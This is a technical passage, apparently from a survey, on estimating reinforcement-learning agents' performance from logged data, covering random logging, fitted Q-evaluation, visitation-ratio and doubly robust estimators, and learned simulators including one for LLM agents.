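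In a deterministic maze, then, the log needs only one example of the agent's move in each square on its route. But a random walker may never reach those squares. Suppose the route is a straight east-west corridor that starts at a closed end, where moves north and south hit the walls. The agent walks 200 squares in 200 steps. In 1,000 steps, a random walker gets 50 squares along the corridor in about 5% of episodes, 100 squares in about one in 70,000, and 200 squares in about one in 2 × 10¹⁸.

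The walker chooses each of the four moves with equal probability in every square it reaches, so action coverage is perfect there, but state coverage is poor. No estimator can make up for that from the log alone. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a log contains no information about what to do in a state the behaviour policy never visited.

Random behaviour covers enough states for an algorithm to learn some small tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two algorithms on 5,000 steps of random behaviour in two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a two-joint arm. Both algorithms learned both tasks. For larger tasks, they used logs from trained or partly trained policies, because random behaviour generally doesn't cover enough of the states.

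However, they tested learning rather than evaluation. An agent can learn to act well from inaccurate values as long as the best action still has the highest value, but evaluation requires the values to be accurate. Both algorithms performed well in the pendulum task, but one had noticeably less stable value estimates.

Factors other than a task's size also affect what random data can reveal. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) studied agents that learn to schedule jobs, and found that random logs had greater coverage than logs that mostly followed scheduling rules. It also found that the agents' performance tracked coverage, however the log achieved it. Among the alternatives to the random log, only the one with the least coverage gave significantly worse results. Scheduling probably suits random behaviour because any sequence of choices eventually produces a complete schedule, so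 a random policy can't get stuck near the start.

A random log also provides on-policy data about the random policy, which can help identify good actions. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) reports that in many benchmark tasks, picking the action with the highest expected return if all later actions are random is optimal. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), made the tasks less predictable by sometimes repeating actions, and this rule still approximately solved more than half of them. But if only one sequence of actions earns a reward, a random policy has to find nearly the whole sequence by chance. Even when the rule works, it estimates the random policy's value, not the target policy's.

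Some environments can start from any state, so a random policy doesn't have to reach the distant states by itself. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, used this to generate training data for navigation tasks with a single goal. They picked a state at random, tried each action there, followed each with a limited number of random moves, and labelled the action with the highest return as the right one. A tester who can place the maze agent in any square could cover the whole corridor in the same way.

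### Scoring the agent's choices in random states

A common shortcut is to take the states from a random policy's log, work out what the agent would do in each, and report how often it picks the right action. This takes one decision per state and no live runs, but it requires knowing the right actions. The score can be precise. With 1,000 independently sampled states and an accuracy of 99%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points.

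Even a precise score may be a poor predictor of the success rate. The table shows what happens to an agent that has to cover 200 squares, first if any mistake is fatal, and then if each mistake is a step backwards it can recover from.

| Right moves | Success rate if any mistake is fatal | Average steps needed if mistakes are steps back |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 82% | 200 |
| 99% | 13% | 204 |
| 98% | 2% | 208 |
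| 90% | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 250 |
| 70% | 1 × 10⁻³¹ | 500 |

If mistakes are fatal, an agent that scores 99% succeeds 13% of the time, and one that scores 98% succeeds 2% of the time. Small uncertainty in the score therefore becomes large uncertainty in the success rate, and a 95% interval of 98.4% to 99.6% corresponds to a success rate between 4% and 45%. If the agent can undo its mistakes, both agents get out well within 1,000 steps, and so does one that is right only 70% of the time.

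It is possible to write down exactly what the score leaves out. Let V*(s) be the best achievable value from state s, and Q*(s, a) the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. With γ = 1, the agent's shortfall from the best policy is

V*(s₀) − V(π) = E_π[ Σₜ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

This holds because Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected reward plus the expected V* of the next state, so the V* terms cancel between consecutive steps and only the rewards remain. Each term in the sum is the value the agent loses through one choice. The score replaces this loss with 0 for a right action and 1 for a wrong one, so a fatal mistake counts the same as a harmless one. It also averages over the states that the random policy visits, whereas E_π averages over the states that the agent visits.

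Averaging over the wrong states can hide a complete failure. Suppose an agent always moves correctly in the first 50 squares of the corridor and moves at random after that. A random walker spends less than 1% of its time beyond square 50, so the agent would score over 99% but almost never get out. The score can also be too low. A random walker may spend a lot of time in dead ends, and an agent that never enters them would score lower for not knowing how to leave.

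### Mixing random and competent behaviour

A better log than a purely random one combines competent behaviour, which reaches the relevant states, with random behaviour, which shows what other actions do there. Suppose an older maze agent chooses the moves, except that 2% of the time the computer picks one of the four at random. At each step, the older agent's choice has a probability of 0.985 and each other move 0.005. If a new deterministic agent would make the same 200 moves as the old one, about one logged episode in 21 matches all of its moves. That falls to about one in 4,000 if the two agents disagree at one step, and about one in 800,000 if they disagree at two.

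A logged episode is most likely to match the new agent's choices throughout when the log departs from the old agent about as often as the new agent does, so more randomness isn't necessarily better. If the old agent makes 10% of its moves at random, one match takes 5.9 million episodes when the two agents agree on every move and about 220 million when they disagree on one. Such logs are therefore useful for evaluating modest changes to an existing agent, but not a completely different one.

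Most of the design theory covers only one-step problems. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform logging minimises the worst-case error of ordinary importance sampling when the designer knows nothing about the target policy or the rewards, but it can be very inefficient when the designer knows something about them. They simulated a choice between 10,000 actions, with a target policy that picks evenly among the ten best. A log of 1,000 records that concentrated on the ten actions with the highest predicted rewards gave as accurate an estimate as a uniform log of 100,000.

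A uniform log of 1,000 records contains, on average, one of the target's ten actions, and 37% of such logs contain none, which gives an estimate of 0. Any record that contains one has a weight of 1,000, so a single success in the log gives an estimate of 1. The simulated estimates from small uniform logs did cluster at 0 and 1.

For several candidate target policies, Douglas and colleagues take their formula for a single known target and replace π(a | s) with the square root of the candidates' average squared probability. Suppose one candidate always picks A, another picks A and B equally often, and both actions are equally rewarding. The candidates pick A 75% of the time on average, but the best logging policy picks it only 69% of the time, because actions that are rare in the log get large weights.

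These designs depend on predicted rewards, and very noisy predictions can make the log worse than a uniform one. Douglas and colleagues therefore recommend shrinking uncertain predictions towards the average. If the target policy is unknown, they prefer a log that moderately favours promising actions to one that always takes the most promising, because more data doesn't reduce the bias from actions missing from the log. They leave sequential decisions to future work.

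Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, consider logs from a policy that makes no random choices. Such logs lack coverage, so standard reweighting gives estimates that are too low. Their method instead uses the randomness in users' clicks. Users may click on any item in a ranking, so the weights can compare how likely each item is to be clicked under the logging policy and the policy being evaluated. The method requires the reward after a click to be independent of the other items shown, and it covers only one-step decisions.

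For multi-step problems, the log has to cover states as well as actions. *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (2025) designs data collection for a set of policies known in advance. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, describe a single logging policy that works for any target policy, even one not known in advance. The ideal logging policy maximises the sum of log d(s, a, t) over all states, actions and steps, where d(s, a, t) is the probability that the logging policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. This objective heavily penalises leaving any combination rare.

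At the maximum, a small shift towards another policy π can't increase the sum, so the sum of (d_π − d)/d is at most zero. With S states, A actions and H steps, this means that

Σ d_π(s, a, t) / d(s, a, t) ≤ S · A · H

for every policy π. The terms on the left are visitation ratios, so no target policy can stray too far from the log on average. If the analyst uses N episodes to estimate how the environment behaves, and calculates the target's value from those estimates, the error is at most roughly H√(SA/N). The number of episodes needed therefore grows with the square of the episode length instead of exponentially.

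The formula still gives a large number of episodes, about 4 × 10¹² for a maze with 400 squares, 1,000 steps and a tolerated error of 0.02. It allows for a reward at every step, though, so it is pessimistic for the maze. Finding the ideal logging policy also requires knowing how the environment behaves, so Ridel and Cohen use a first round of live episodes to approximate it. Their results are theoretical and apply to environments with finitely many states.

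Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, let the designer decide how much each combination of state and action matters. Their algorithm repeatedly compares desired with actual visits and steers towards the combinations furthest behind. A single parameter determines whether it prioritises average coverage or the worst-covered combination. The version they analyse assumes a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. Anyone who knew those probabilities and the rewards for the maze could calculate the agent's value directly, without a log.

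## Can learned value functions or visitation ratios cope with long episodes?

Importance sampling fails on long episodes even in tasks that look easy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe a task with one state and two actions. A short log of random choices is enough to estimate the average reward of each action, and those averages give the value of any policy. But for a deterministic policy, the importance weight of a 50-step episode is either 0 or 2⁵⁰, because the weight depends on the whole sequence of actions even though every action leads back to the same state.

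Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) learns how much return the target policy would collect from each state, while visitation-ratio methods learn how often it would visit each state. Both can keep the error from growing exponentially with episode length, but their estimates depend on how well the learned function fits.

### Fitted Q-evaluation step by step

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the target policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation

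Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the next actions a′. The value of an action is thus its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed FQE, which solves this equation by repeated regression:

1. Cut the logged episodes into transitions (s, a, r, s′).
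2. Begin with any function Q₀, such as zero everywhere.
3. Work out what the target policy would do in each next state s′, and compute the regression target y = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′). If the task itself ended with this transition, y is just r. (Time-outs are a separate problem.)
4. Fit a new function Qₖ that predicts y from s and a, by minimising the average of (Qₖ(s, a) − y)².
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been K rounds.
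6. Average Σ π(a | s₀) Q_K(s₀, a) over the logged starting states.

Suppose the maze agent starts 200 steps from the exit and Q₀ is zero. The first round gives a value of 1 only to the final move, and each further round carries that value one step back, so it reaches the start after 200 rounds. The 200 transitions can come from 200 different episodes. With γ = 1 and exact regression, Qₖ is the expected reward over the next k steps, so 1,000 rounds would give the probability of getting out within the limit. With γ below 1, exact regression shrinks the initial error by a factor of γ per round. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial size takes 459 rounds with γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 with γ = 0.999.

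FQE needs the target agent's choice in every logged next state, though not the behaviour policy's probabilities. A log of 10,000 timed-out maze episodes contains 10 million such states, whereas the nine-day live test required only 399,000 decisions. For an agent built on an LLM, FQE on the full log could therefore take more computation than running the agent. But the choices stay the same from round to round, so the analyst can store them, and the agent can make many of them in parallel. If the agent has no memory, a maze with 400 squares requires only 400 choices.

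An alternative to fitting in rounds is to look for a single function that satisfies the Bellman equation as closely as possible on the log. In *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021) explain why this gives biased values when the environment is random. Suppose state X leads to Y or Z with equal probability, and Y then gives a reward of 1 and Z a reward of 0. The true values of X, Y and Z are 0.5, 1 and 0. Minimising all the squared differences at once gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, because moving the values of Y and Z closer together makes the step from X look more predictable than it is. FQE avoids this by keeping the previous function fixed while it fits the next one. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the bias was pronounced when the target policy was close to the behaviour policy. When the two were far apart, other errors mattered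 too, and fitting a single function was competitive with FQE and more stable.

Le and colleagues tested FQE on an eight-by-eight grid with holes, where it was about as accurate as the best reweighting methods. They also tested it on a car-racing game with image states and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. There, with a log of about 94,000 transitions, FQE was much more accurate than the reweighting methods.

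### What the learned function must be able to represent

The regression chooses from a class of functions, such as all those that a particular neural network can represent. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result showing that FQE can diverge even with unlimited data, exact regression and a one-parameter class that contains the true Q.

For example, suppose there are two states, the target policy moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there, and every reward is 0. The class gives the states the values θ and 2θ, so it contains the true values, at θ = 0. For any current guess θ, the regression target is 2γθ in both states. Only the zero function in the class gives both states the same value, so no function fits the target exactly unless θ is already 0. If equal numbers of transitions start in each state, the best fit multiplies θ by 1.2γ. With γ = 0.99, the error grows by a factor of 1.188 each round,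 and after 100 rounds it is about 30 million times its initial size.

The missing condition is Bellman completeness. For every function in the class that step 3 might start from, the exact average of the targets must also be in the class. A table with a separate entry for every state and action always meets this condition, and a maze with 400 squares and four moves needs only 1,600 entries. Neural networks are not guaranteed to meet it. Switching to a larger class can make things worse, as Jiang and Xie point out, because the condition then has to hold for more functions.

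*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) gives an algorithm that does not need completeness when values are a linear function of known features. The algorithm requires good coverage and a log of whole episodes rather than separate transitions.

### Actions missing from the log

Step 3 uses the value of the action that the target policy would take in s′, whether or not the log contains that action there. If it doesn't, no data constrain that value. The fitted function extrapolates it from other logged examples, and the next round uses it as if it were correct. Researchers call the resulting error extrapolation error.

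At the earlier fork, the logged agent always turned west. If the new agent always turns east, importance sampling gives every logged episode that passes the fork a weight of zero, which at least makes it clear that the log has no data on turning east. FQE instead gives a plausible estimate based on what happened at other forks. That estimate may be about right if the forks are alike, but the logged data can't be used to check it.

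### How small biases grow

Errors carry over from one round to the next. If every round adds a bias of c, the total after many rounds is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

A bias of 0.01 per round therefore becomes 0.1 with γ = 0.9, 1 with γ = 0.99 and 10 with γ = 0.999.

Actions missing from the logs can cause this kind of bias. Suppose all actions are equally good, but the fitted function always rates one unlogged action 0.5 above the others, and the target policy picks that action 2% of the time. Each round then adds about 0.01 of bias, so with γ = 0.999 the estimate ends up about 10 too high.

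Whether an error of 10 matters depends on the task. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, values can reach 1,000, and 10 is 1% of the range. In the maze, where the return is at most 1, an error of 10 would make the estimate meaningless. To keep the maze estimate within 0.02 of the truth, the average bias per round could be no more than 0.00002.

Jiang and Xie give an exact formula for the error that results from using any function f in place of Q:

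V̂ − V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E_π[ f(s, a) − (r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) f(s′, a′)) ]

where E_π averages over the target policy's discounted visits. Positive and negative differences can cancel, so a function that is wrong in many places may still give an accurate estimate. However, the regression makes the differences small on the log, while the formula averages them over the states and actions that the target policy visits.

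For a close relative of FQE, Jiang and Xie prove that the error is at most of the order of

V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C/n)

where V_max is the largest possible return, C is the largest visitation ratio and n is the number of transitions. (The full formula also has a term for the size of the function class, which must be Bellman complete.) In the task with one state and two actions, C is 2 for a deterministic target policy and a random log. The corresponding figure for importance sampling is 2 to the power of the episode length.

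C can still be enormous if the log has too little data from the states that the evaluated policy visits. Le and colleagues mention "combination lock" tasks, in which only one sequence of actions leads forward and FQE needs exponentially many samples. The 200-square corridor has the same problem when the logged actions are random, because the walker almost never reaches the far end and the visitation ratio there is extremely high.

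Bias has fewer rounds to build up if each regression target includes several logged rewards before switching to the learned value. But the logged actions then need ratios again, and multiplying those ratios brings back some of the variance. In *MINT*, Han, Cho and colleagues (2026) replace the product with a random stopping rule that is more likely to continue where the two policies disagree. They tested it mainly as a way to train agents.

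### Weighting states instead of action sequences

A policy's value depends only on how often it visits each state and action and on the average reward there. Write d_π(s, a) for the discounted share of its time that the target policy spends taking action a in state s. Then

V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d_π(s, a) · r(s, a)

The log contains states and actions in different proportions, d_b(s, a). The visitation ratio ω(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_b(s, a) corrects for this, so the estimate is

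V̂ = 1/(1 − γ) · (average of ω(s, a) · r over all logged steps)

Each step's weight is the ratio for its state times the ratio for its action. The weight does not depend on how many decisions came before it.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this in the 2018 paper *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* with states arranged in a circle. In their example, the behaviour policy moves clockwise 70% of the time and the target policy moves anticlockwise 70% of the time. In the long run, both policies spend equal time in every state, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere and the weight of a step is either 3/7 or 7/3. But the product of the action ratios over 100 steps has an expected square of about 4 × 10²⁴.

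The difficulty is that nobody knows d_π without running the target policy. Liu and colleagues get round this with a balance condition. The target policy can be in a state only because the episode started there or because an earlier step led there, so its visits must equal its starts plus its discounted arrivals. In terms of the log, this means that

E_log[ω(s, a) · (f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′))] = (1 − γ) · E[f(s₀, a₀)]

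for every function f, where the target policy picks a′ and a₀. If f is 1 for one particular square and move and 0 for all others, this is the balance for that square and move alone.

With images or continuous measurements, the same state rarely occurs twice, so the analyst can't check the balance state by state. Liu and colleagues instead train two functions against each other, using a version of the condition for states alone. One is a candidate for the state ratio, and the other is the test function f, chosen from some class to make the imbalance as large as possible. The algorithm adjusts the candidate until this largest imbalance is small. If the class of test functions contains the target policy's true value function, the largest imbalance is an upper limit on the estimate's error, apart from sampling error. The method also requires that the behaviour policy visits every state and that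 the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next.

In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, the method was almost as accurate as running the target policy. Its error fell as episodes got longer, while the errors of the importance sampling methods rose. It also generally did better in a pendulum task and a traffic-light simulation. The taxi test was favourable, though, because the log probably covered the relevant states well. The target policy had been trained for 1,000 rounds, and the behaviour policy was either the same policy after 950 rounds or a mixture of the two.

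Liu and colleagues' method needs the probabilities of the logged actions to compute the action ratios. DualDICE (2019) estimates ω(s, a) directly, without computing the action ratios separately, so it also works when the policy that produced the logs is unknown. In 2020, GenDICE and GradientDICE extended the approach to undiscounted long-run averages. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, note that guarantees for such methods generally require a class of test functions rich enough to detect every wrong ratio. This condition is similar to Bellman completeness and can be just as restrictive.

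Their own method, fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE), carries visits forwards from the starting states without using test functions, whereas FQE carries values backwards from the rewards. In each round, FORE takes the logged data, weighted by the current ratio, moves it one step ahead under the target policy, mixes in the starting states and fits a new ratio to the result. Without fitting error, each round shrinks the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from the true ratio by at least a factor of γ. The fitting step uses the same measure, so it can't undo this progress as the regression did in the two-state example. The class of functions therefore only has to contain the true ratio.

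FORE still requires the log to cover the target policy's first actions and the actions it would take after each logged step. If coverage is incomplete, a modified version counts only the rewards that the target policy would collect before it first leaves the covered region. When rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value and an estimate of how much of the policy's time the log covers. For the corridor and a random log, the bound would be 0, but the low coverage would show that the bound is weak evidence about the agent.

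Visitation ratios can stabilise FQE as well. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace its instability to weighting states in the regression by their frequency in the log. Weighting them by the target policy's visits restores convergence. In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, a target policy that starts in state 1 spends 1% of its discounted time there and 99% in state 2. With these weights, each round multiplies θ by 0.992 instead of 1.188. With weights from FORE, the estimate approaches the truth as the log grows, provided that coverage is good and the function classes for Q and the ratio contain the true Q and the true ratio.

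### Correcting a value function with logged rewards

Doubly robust estimators start from a learned value function and use importance weights only to correct its errors. Jiang and Li define theirs backwards from the end of the episode:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

Here Q̂ is the learned function, V̂(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q̂(s, a), ρₜ is the ratio of action probabilities and D is 0 after the last step. The estimate is the average of D₀ over the logged episodes. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the estimate is the same as that of per-decision importance sampling.

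Suppose an episode has two steps, and at each step action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. The behaviour policy picks A and B equally often, so the four possible episodes are equally common in the log. The target policy picks A with probability 0.9, so its value is 1.8. In the table, the wrong value function is Q̂ = 1 for both actions at both steps. The wrong weights are computed as if the behaviour policy picked A 60% of the time, which gives ratios of 1.5 for A and 0.25 for B instead of 1.8 and 0.2.

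| Episode | Per-decision, right weights | Doubly robust, only values wrong | Doubly robust, only weights wrong | Doubly robust, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 5.04 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 2.50 |
| A, B | 1.80 | 2.44 | 1.80 | 2.13 |
| B, A | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| B, B | 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.80 | 0.94 |
| Average | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.64 |

If the value function is right, the bracket in the formula is zero at every step, so the weights make no difference. If the weights are right, the average of ρQ̂(s, a) over the behaviour policy's choices equals V̂(s), so whatever Q̂ adds through the first term, the bracket subtracts on average. Even the wrong value function helped here by reducing the variance per episode from 3.95 to 0.69.

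Q̂ must be learned from different episodes than those used to correct it, or the estimate may be biased, so Jiang and Li suggest splitting the logged episodes into two sets.

A good value function removes the variance from the behaviour policy's random choices, but not the variance from the environment, which the squared weights still multiply. In the earlier example of 10-step episodes that succeed with probability 0.3 whatever the agent does, estimating the value of the 0.9 target policy with a standard error of 0.02 would still take about 74,000 episodes, even with a perfect value function. This matches Jiang and Li's lower bound for tasks in which no two histories lead to the same state. If different histories can lead to the same state, the bound is lower, and other estimators may do better.

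### Blending the two kinds of estimate

Thomas and Brunskill divide the weights at each step by their sum over all episodes, as in weighted importance sampling. The resulting weighted doubly robust estimate has some bias in small logs, but in a test on a four-by-four grid, its mean squared error was at most about a tenth that of any other reweighting method.

The weighted doubly robust estimate did not always beat the learned values alone, which Thomas and Brunskill computed from an approximate model of the task. In one task that the model could not represent accurately, the model's error levelled off as the log grew, while the weighted doubly robust estimate's error kept falling. In another task, the model was accurate but the environment was random, and the model did better because it didn't multiply random outcomes by uneven weights.

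Their estimator MAGIC, short for "model and guided importance sampling combining", blends the two. It first makes a series of estimates that use reweighted rewards for the first j steps and learned values for the rest. A small j gives more bias and less variance. It then averages these estimates with weights x, which are non-negative, add up to 1 and minimise

xᵀ(Ω + bbᵀ)x

where Ω is the estimated covariance matrix of the estimates and b is the list of their estimated biases. This expression is the variance of the blend plus its squared bias.

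The biases are hard to estimate because they depend on the true value. Thomas and Brunskill approximate each estimate's bias by its distance from a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. Suppose the learned values alone give 0.50 with a standard error of 0.01. The weighted doubly robust estimate is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and its interval runs from 0.23 to 0.37, so the estimated bias of the learned values is 0.13. If the two errors are independent, the learned values get 36% of the weight and the blended estimate is 0.37. If the same two estimates came from a log 25 times smaller, the interval would include 0.50 and the learned values would get 99% of the weight. With a log 100 times larger, they would get less than 1%.

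MAGIC did best in a task that hid part of the state early in each episode. It could use reweighting for the early steps, where the model was wrong, and the model after that. A version that could only mix an estimate using reweighting throughout with one using the model throughout did worse.

If a log of long episodes lacks the ones with the largest importance weights, the confidence interval can be narrow and still miss the true value. MAGIC would then overestimate the bias of accurate learned values.

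### When long horizons become tractable

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive the smallest mean squared error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples, given what the analyst can assume about the environment. The table shows how this minimum scales with the number of episodes, N, and the number of steps in each, T.

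| What happens next can depend on | Best mean squared error | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Proportional to 1/N | The product of action ratios grows more slowly than 1/γᵗ |
| The current state, action and time | Proportional to 1/N | The ratio of visits at step t grows more slowly than 1/γᵗ |
| The current state and action only | Proportional to 1/(NT) | The long-run visitation ratio is bounded, and the process forgets its starting state |

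Under the assumptions in the top two rows, if the ratios grow more slowly than discounting shrinks the rewards, the estimate can approach the true value; otherwise, there are tasks on which no method works. Meeting this condition requires the target policy to be very close to the behaviour policy, as does the similar condition for per-decision weighting.

Under the assumption in the bottom row, every step provides information, so a single episode is enough if it is sufficiently long. For 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, 1/(NT) is a thousandth of 1/N. A taxi that serves passengers indefinitely fits this assumption well, but a maze episode that ends at the exit fits only if the log continues through many restarts. Even with restarts, a random log in the long corridor fails the condition on the visitation ratio.

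Kallus and Uehara's estimator achieves the bottom-row bound by combining a learned value function with visitation ratios. In the notation used here, it is

V̂ = (average of V̂(s₀)) + 1/(1 − γ) · (average of ω(s, a) · (r + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a)))

where the first average is over starting states and the second over logged steps. The estimate approaches the truth if either Q̂ or ω does. Its remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so two mediocre functions can give a good estimate.

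This can remove the bias of 10 from the earlier calculation, but only if the log contains evidence of it. If Q̂ is 10 too high for every state and action, and γ = 0.999, the bracket averages −0.01, and multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) gives a correction of −10. If the bias instead comes from an action missing from the log, the regression fits the logged steps perfectly, so the bracket averages zero and the bias remains.

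### Agents that remember or see only part of the state

FQE and visitation ratios treat two situations as the same if the recorded state is the same. Suppose two forks in the maze look alike, but going east leads to the exit at the first and to a dead end at the second. If the log contains equal numbers of visits to both, FQE gives the move east a value of 0.5. An agent that reaches only the first fork and goes east has a true value of 1, and no amount of data will correct the estimate. Importance sampling would avoid this error because it weights whole episodes. Adding the previous move to the state would also solve the problem if that move shows which fork the agent has reached.

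An agent with memory causes a similar problem even when the environment hides nothing. If the maze agent keeps a map of the squares it has visited, its next move depends on the map, so the state has to include it. A maze with 400 squares has up to 2⁴⁰⁰ possible maps. The analyst can reconstruct the agent's memory at any logged step by feeding the agent the observations up to that point. But after 500 random moves, the map would look nothing like one the agent would make from its own moves. FQE would then learn from the agent's choices in situations that never arise when it runs live.

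The most general solution is to treat the whole history as the state, but *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) shows that the visitation ratio then grows exponentially, just as importance weights do. The ratio for a history is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy, which is the importance weight again. FQE can still give a good estimate if the learned function generalises well from one history to another, but the coverage term in its guarantees also becomes exponential. A short history is often a reasonable compromise, because each remembered step can reduce the bias from hidden information but leaves fewer logged examples of each state.

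Zhang and Jiang study another approach, which Uehara and colleagues proposed in 2022, that uses the later part of an episode as a clue to the hidden state. The analyst learns a function of future observations and actions. From any hidden state, the function's average under the behaviour policy must equal the target policy's value from that state. For agents without memory, the log then has to cover the hidden states rather than every possible history.

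However, this function may have to take enormous values. One obvious way to construct it multiplies the future rewards by the product of the future action ratios, which brings back the exponential growth. Zhang and Jiang prove that the error grows only polynomially with episode length under two further conditions. The first, outcome coverage, requires enough overlap between what the two policies would produce from the current step onward. The second, belief coverage, is a similar requirement for beliefs, which are the probabilities of the hidden states given the history so far. Their main results are for agents without memory and logs with known action probabilities.

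## Can the agent be tested in a learned simulator?

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a model of the environment fitted to logs. The target policy runs in it as it would live, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. For example, a maze agent that keeps a map can build it from its own moves instead of another policy's. The estimate is a plain average over simulated episodes, so there are no importance weights to multiply across steps. However, it is difficult to keep the model close to the real environment for a whole episode.

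### Building and running the simulator

The analyst fits three models to the logged steps. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, another predicts the reward, and the termination model predicts whether the task ends there. The test then goes as follows:

1. Pick a starting state from the log.
2. Let the target policy choose an action.
3. Draw the next state and the reward from the models.
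4. Stop if the termination model ends the task or the episode reaches the step limit. Otherwise go back to step 2.
5. Run M episodes like this and average their returns:

V̂ = (1/M) Σₘ Σₜ γᵗr̂ₜ

where r̂ₜ is the predicted reward at step t of simulated episode m.

In a maze with 400 squares, all three models can be tables of logged frequencies. The simulator and FQE with a table then both calculate how well the target policy would do if the logged frequencies were the true probabilities, so their estimates differ only by chance variation between simulated episodes. The two methods differ more when states are images or text, or when the agent has a memory.

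With a success rate of 30%, 10,000 simulated episodes give a standard error below 0.005, but this measures only the chance variation inside the simulator. Running more episodes requires more decisions from the agent and doesn't reduce errors in the models. The logged agent always turned west at the fork, so the next-state model has no data on what lies to the east. It will still generate an episode that goes east, and that episode will look no different from one based on data.

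### How small errors compound

Suppose that at every step the simulated next state is wrong with probability at most δ. A simulated episode then matches a possible real one for T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵀ, so the error in the estimated success rate is at most

1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ ≤ Tδ

To guarantee an error below 0.02 over 1,000 steps, δ would have to be about 0.00002, the same as the limit on FQE's bias per round in the maze.

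That is the worst case. If the simulator sometimes puts the maze agent one square away from where it should be, the agent walks back and loses a few steps. An error does far more damage if the agent can't undo it. Suppose that whenever the maze agent fails, it spends its last 800 steps in a dead end, pushing against a wall with the exit just behind it. A simulator that lets the agent through once in 1,000 attempts is right 99.9% of the time, but it turns 55% of the failures into successes, which raises the estimated success rate from 30% to 69%.

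Accuracy on the log is also a poor guide to δ, because δ depends on the states that the target policy reaches in the simulator. After one wrong prediction, the model takes its own incorrect output as its next input. That input may be unlike anything in the log, which makes further errors more likely.

### Ending episodes at the wrong time

The termination model affects how many episodes run out of time. Suppose it always detects the exit, but also has a small probability of wrongly ending the episode at every step. The table shows the effect on the maze agent if each success takes exactly 200 steps.

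| Mistaken endings per step | Reaches the exit | Times out | Ends by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29.4% | 63.3% | 7.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24.6% | 25.7% | 49.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 96.0% |

Time-outs fall more than successes because longer episodes have more chances to end by mistake. If the simulator mistakenly ends an episode once per 1,000 steps, the success rate falls by about five points, but the share of time-outs falls from 70% to 26%. The average episode lasts 497 steps instead of 760, so comparing simulated with logged episode lengths can reveal the error.

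The model can also make the opposite error and fail to end an episode that should end. If it does this 10% of the time when the agent reaches the exit, and the agent then wanders until the time limit, the success rate falls to 27% and time-outs rise to 73%. If the reward model still gives a reward for reaching the exit, the agent might collect it twice.

### A simulator for language agents

Text observations make a simulator harder to build. If a language model writes the next web page one token at a time and gets each token right with probability 0.999, a 300-token page is free of errors only 74% of the time. Liu and colleagues' 2026 simulator for LLM agents, the autoregressive diffusion world model (ADWM), avoids this problem by generating each observation as a whole, but errors can still carry over from one step to the next.

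ADWM represents each observation as 64 numbers. A diffusion model generates the next 64 numbers from the history and the agent's latest action, starting from random noise and removing it in 50 small steps. An adapter converts these numbers into eight vectors in the agent's input format, which the agent reads instead of text. Each new agent needs its own adapter, but the rest of the simulator stays the same.

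ADWM also steers the generated observations towards ones that make the target agent's later actions more likely. A real environment doesn't do this, since its response depends on the action and not on which agent chose it. The steering improved ranking in the shopping benchmark, where the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.30 without it, but it could bias the estimated success rate.

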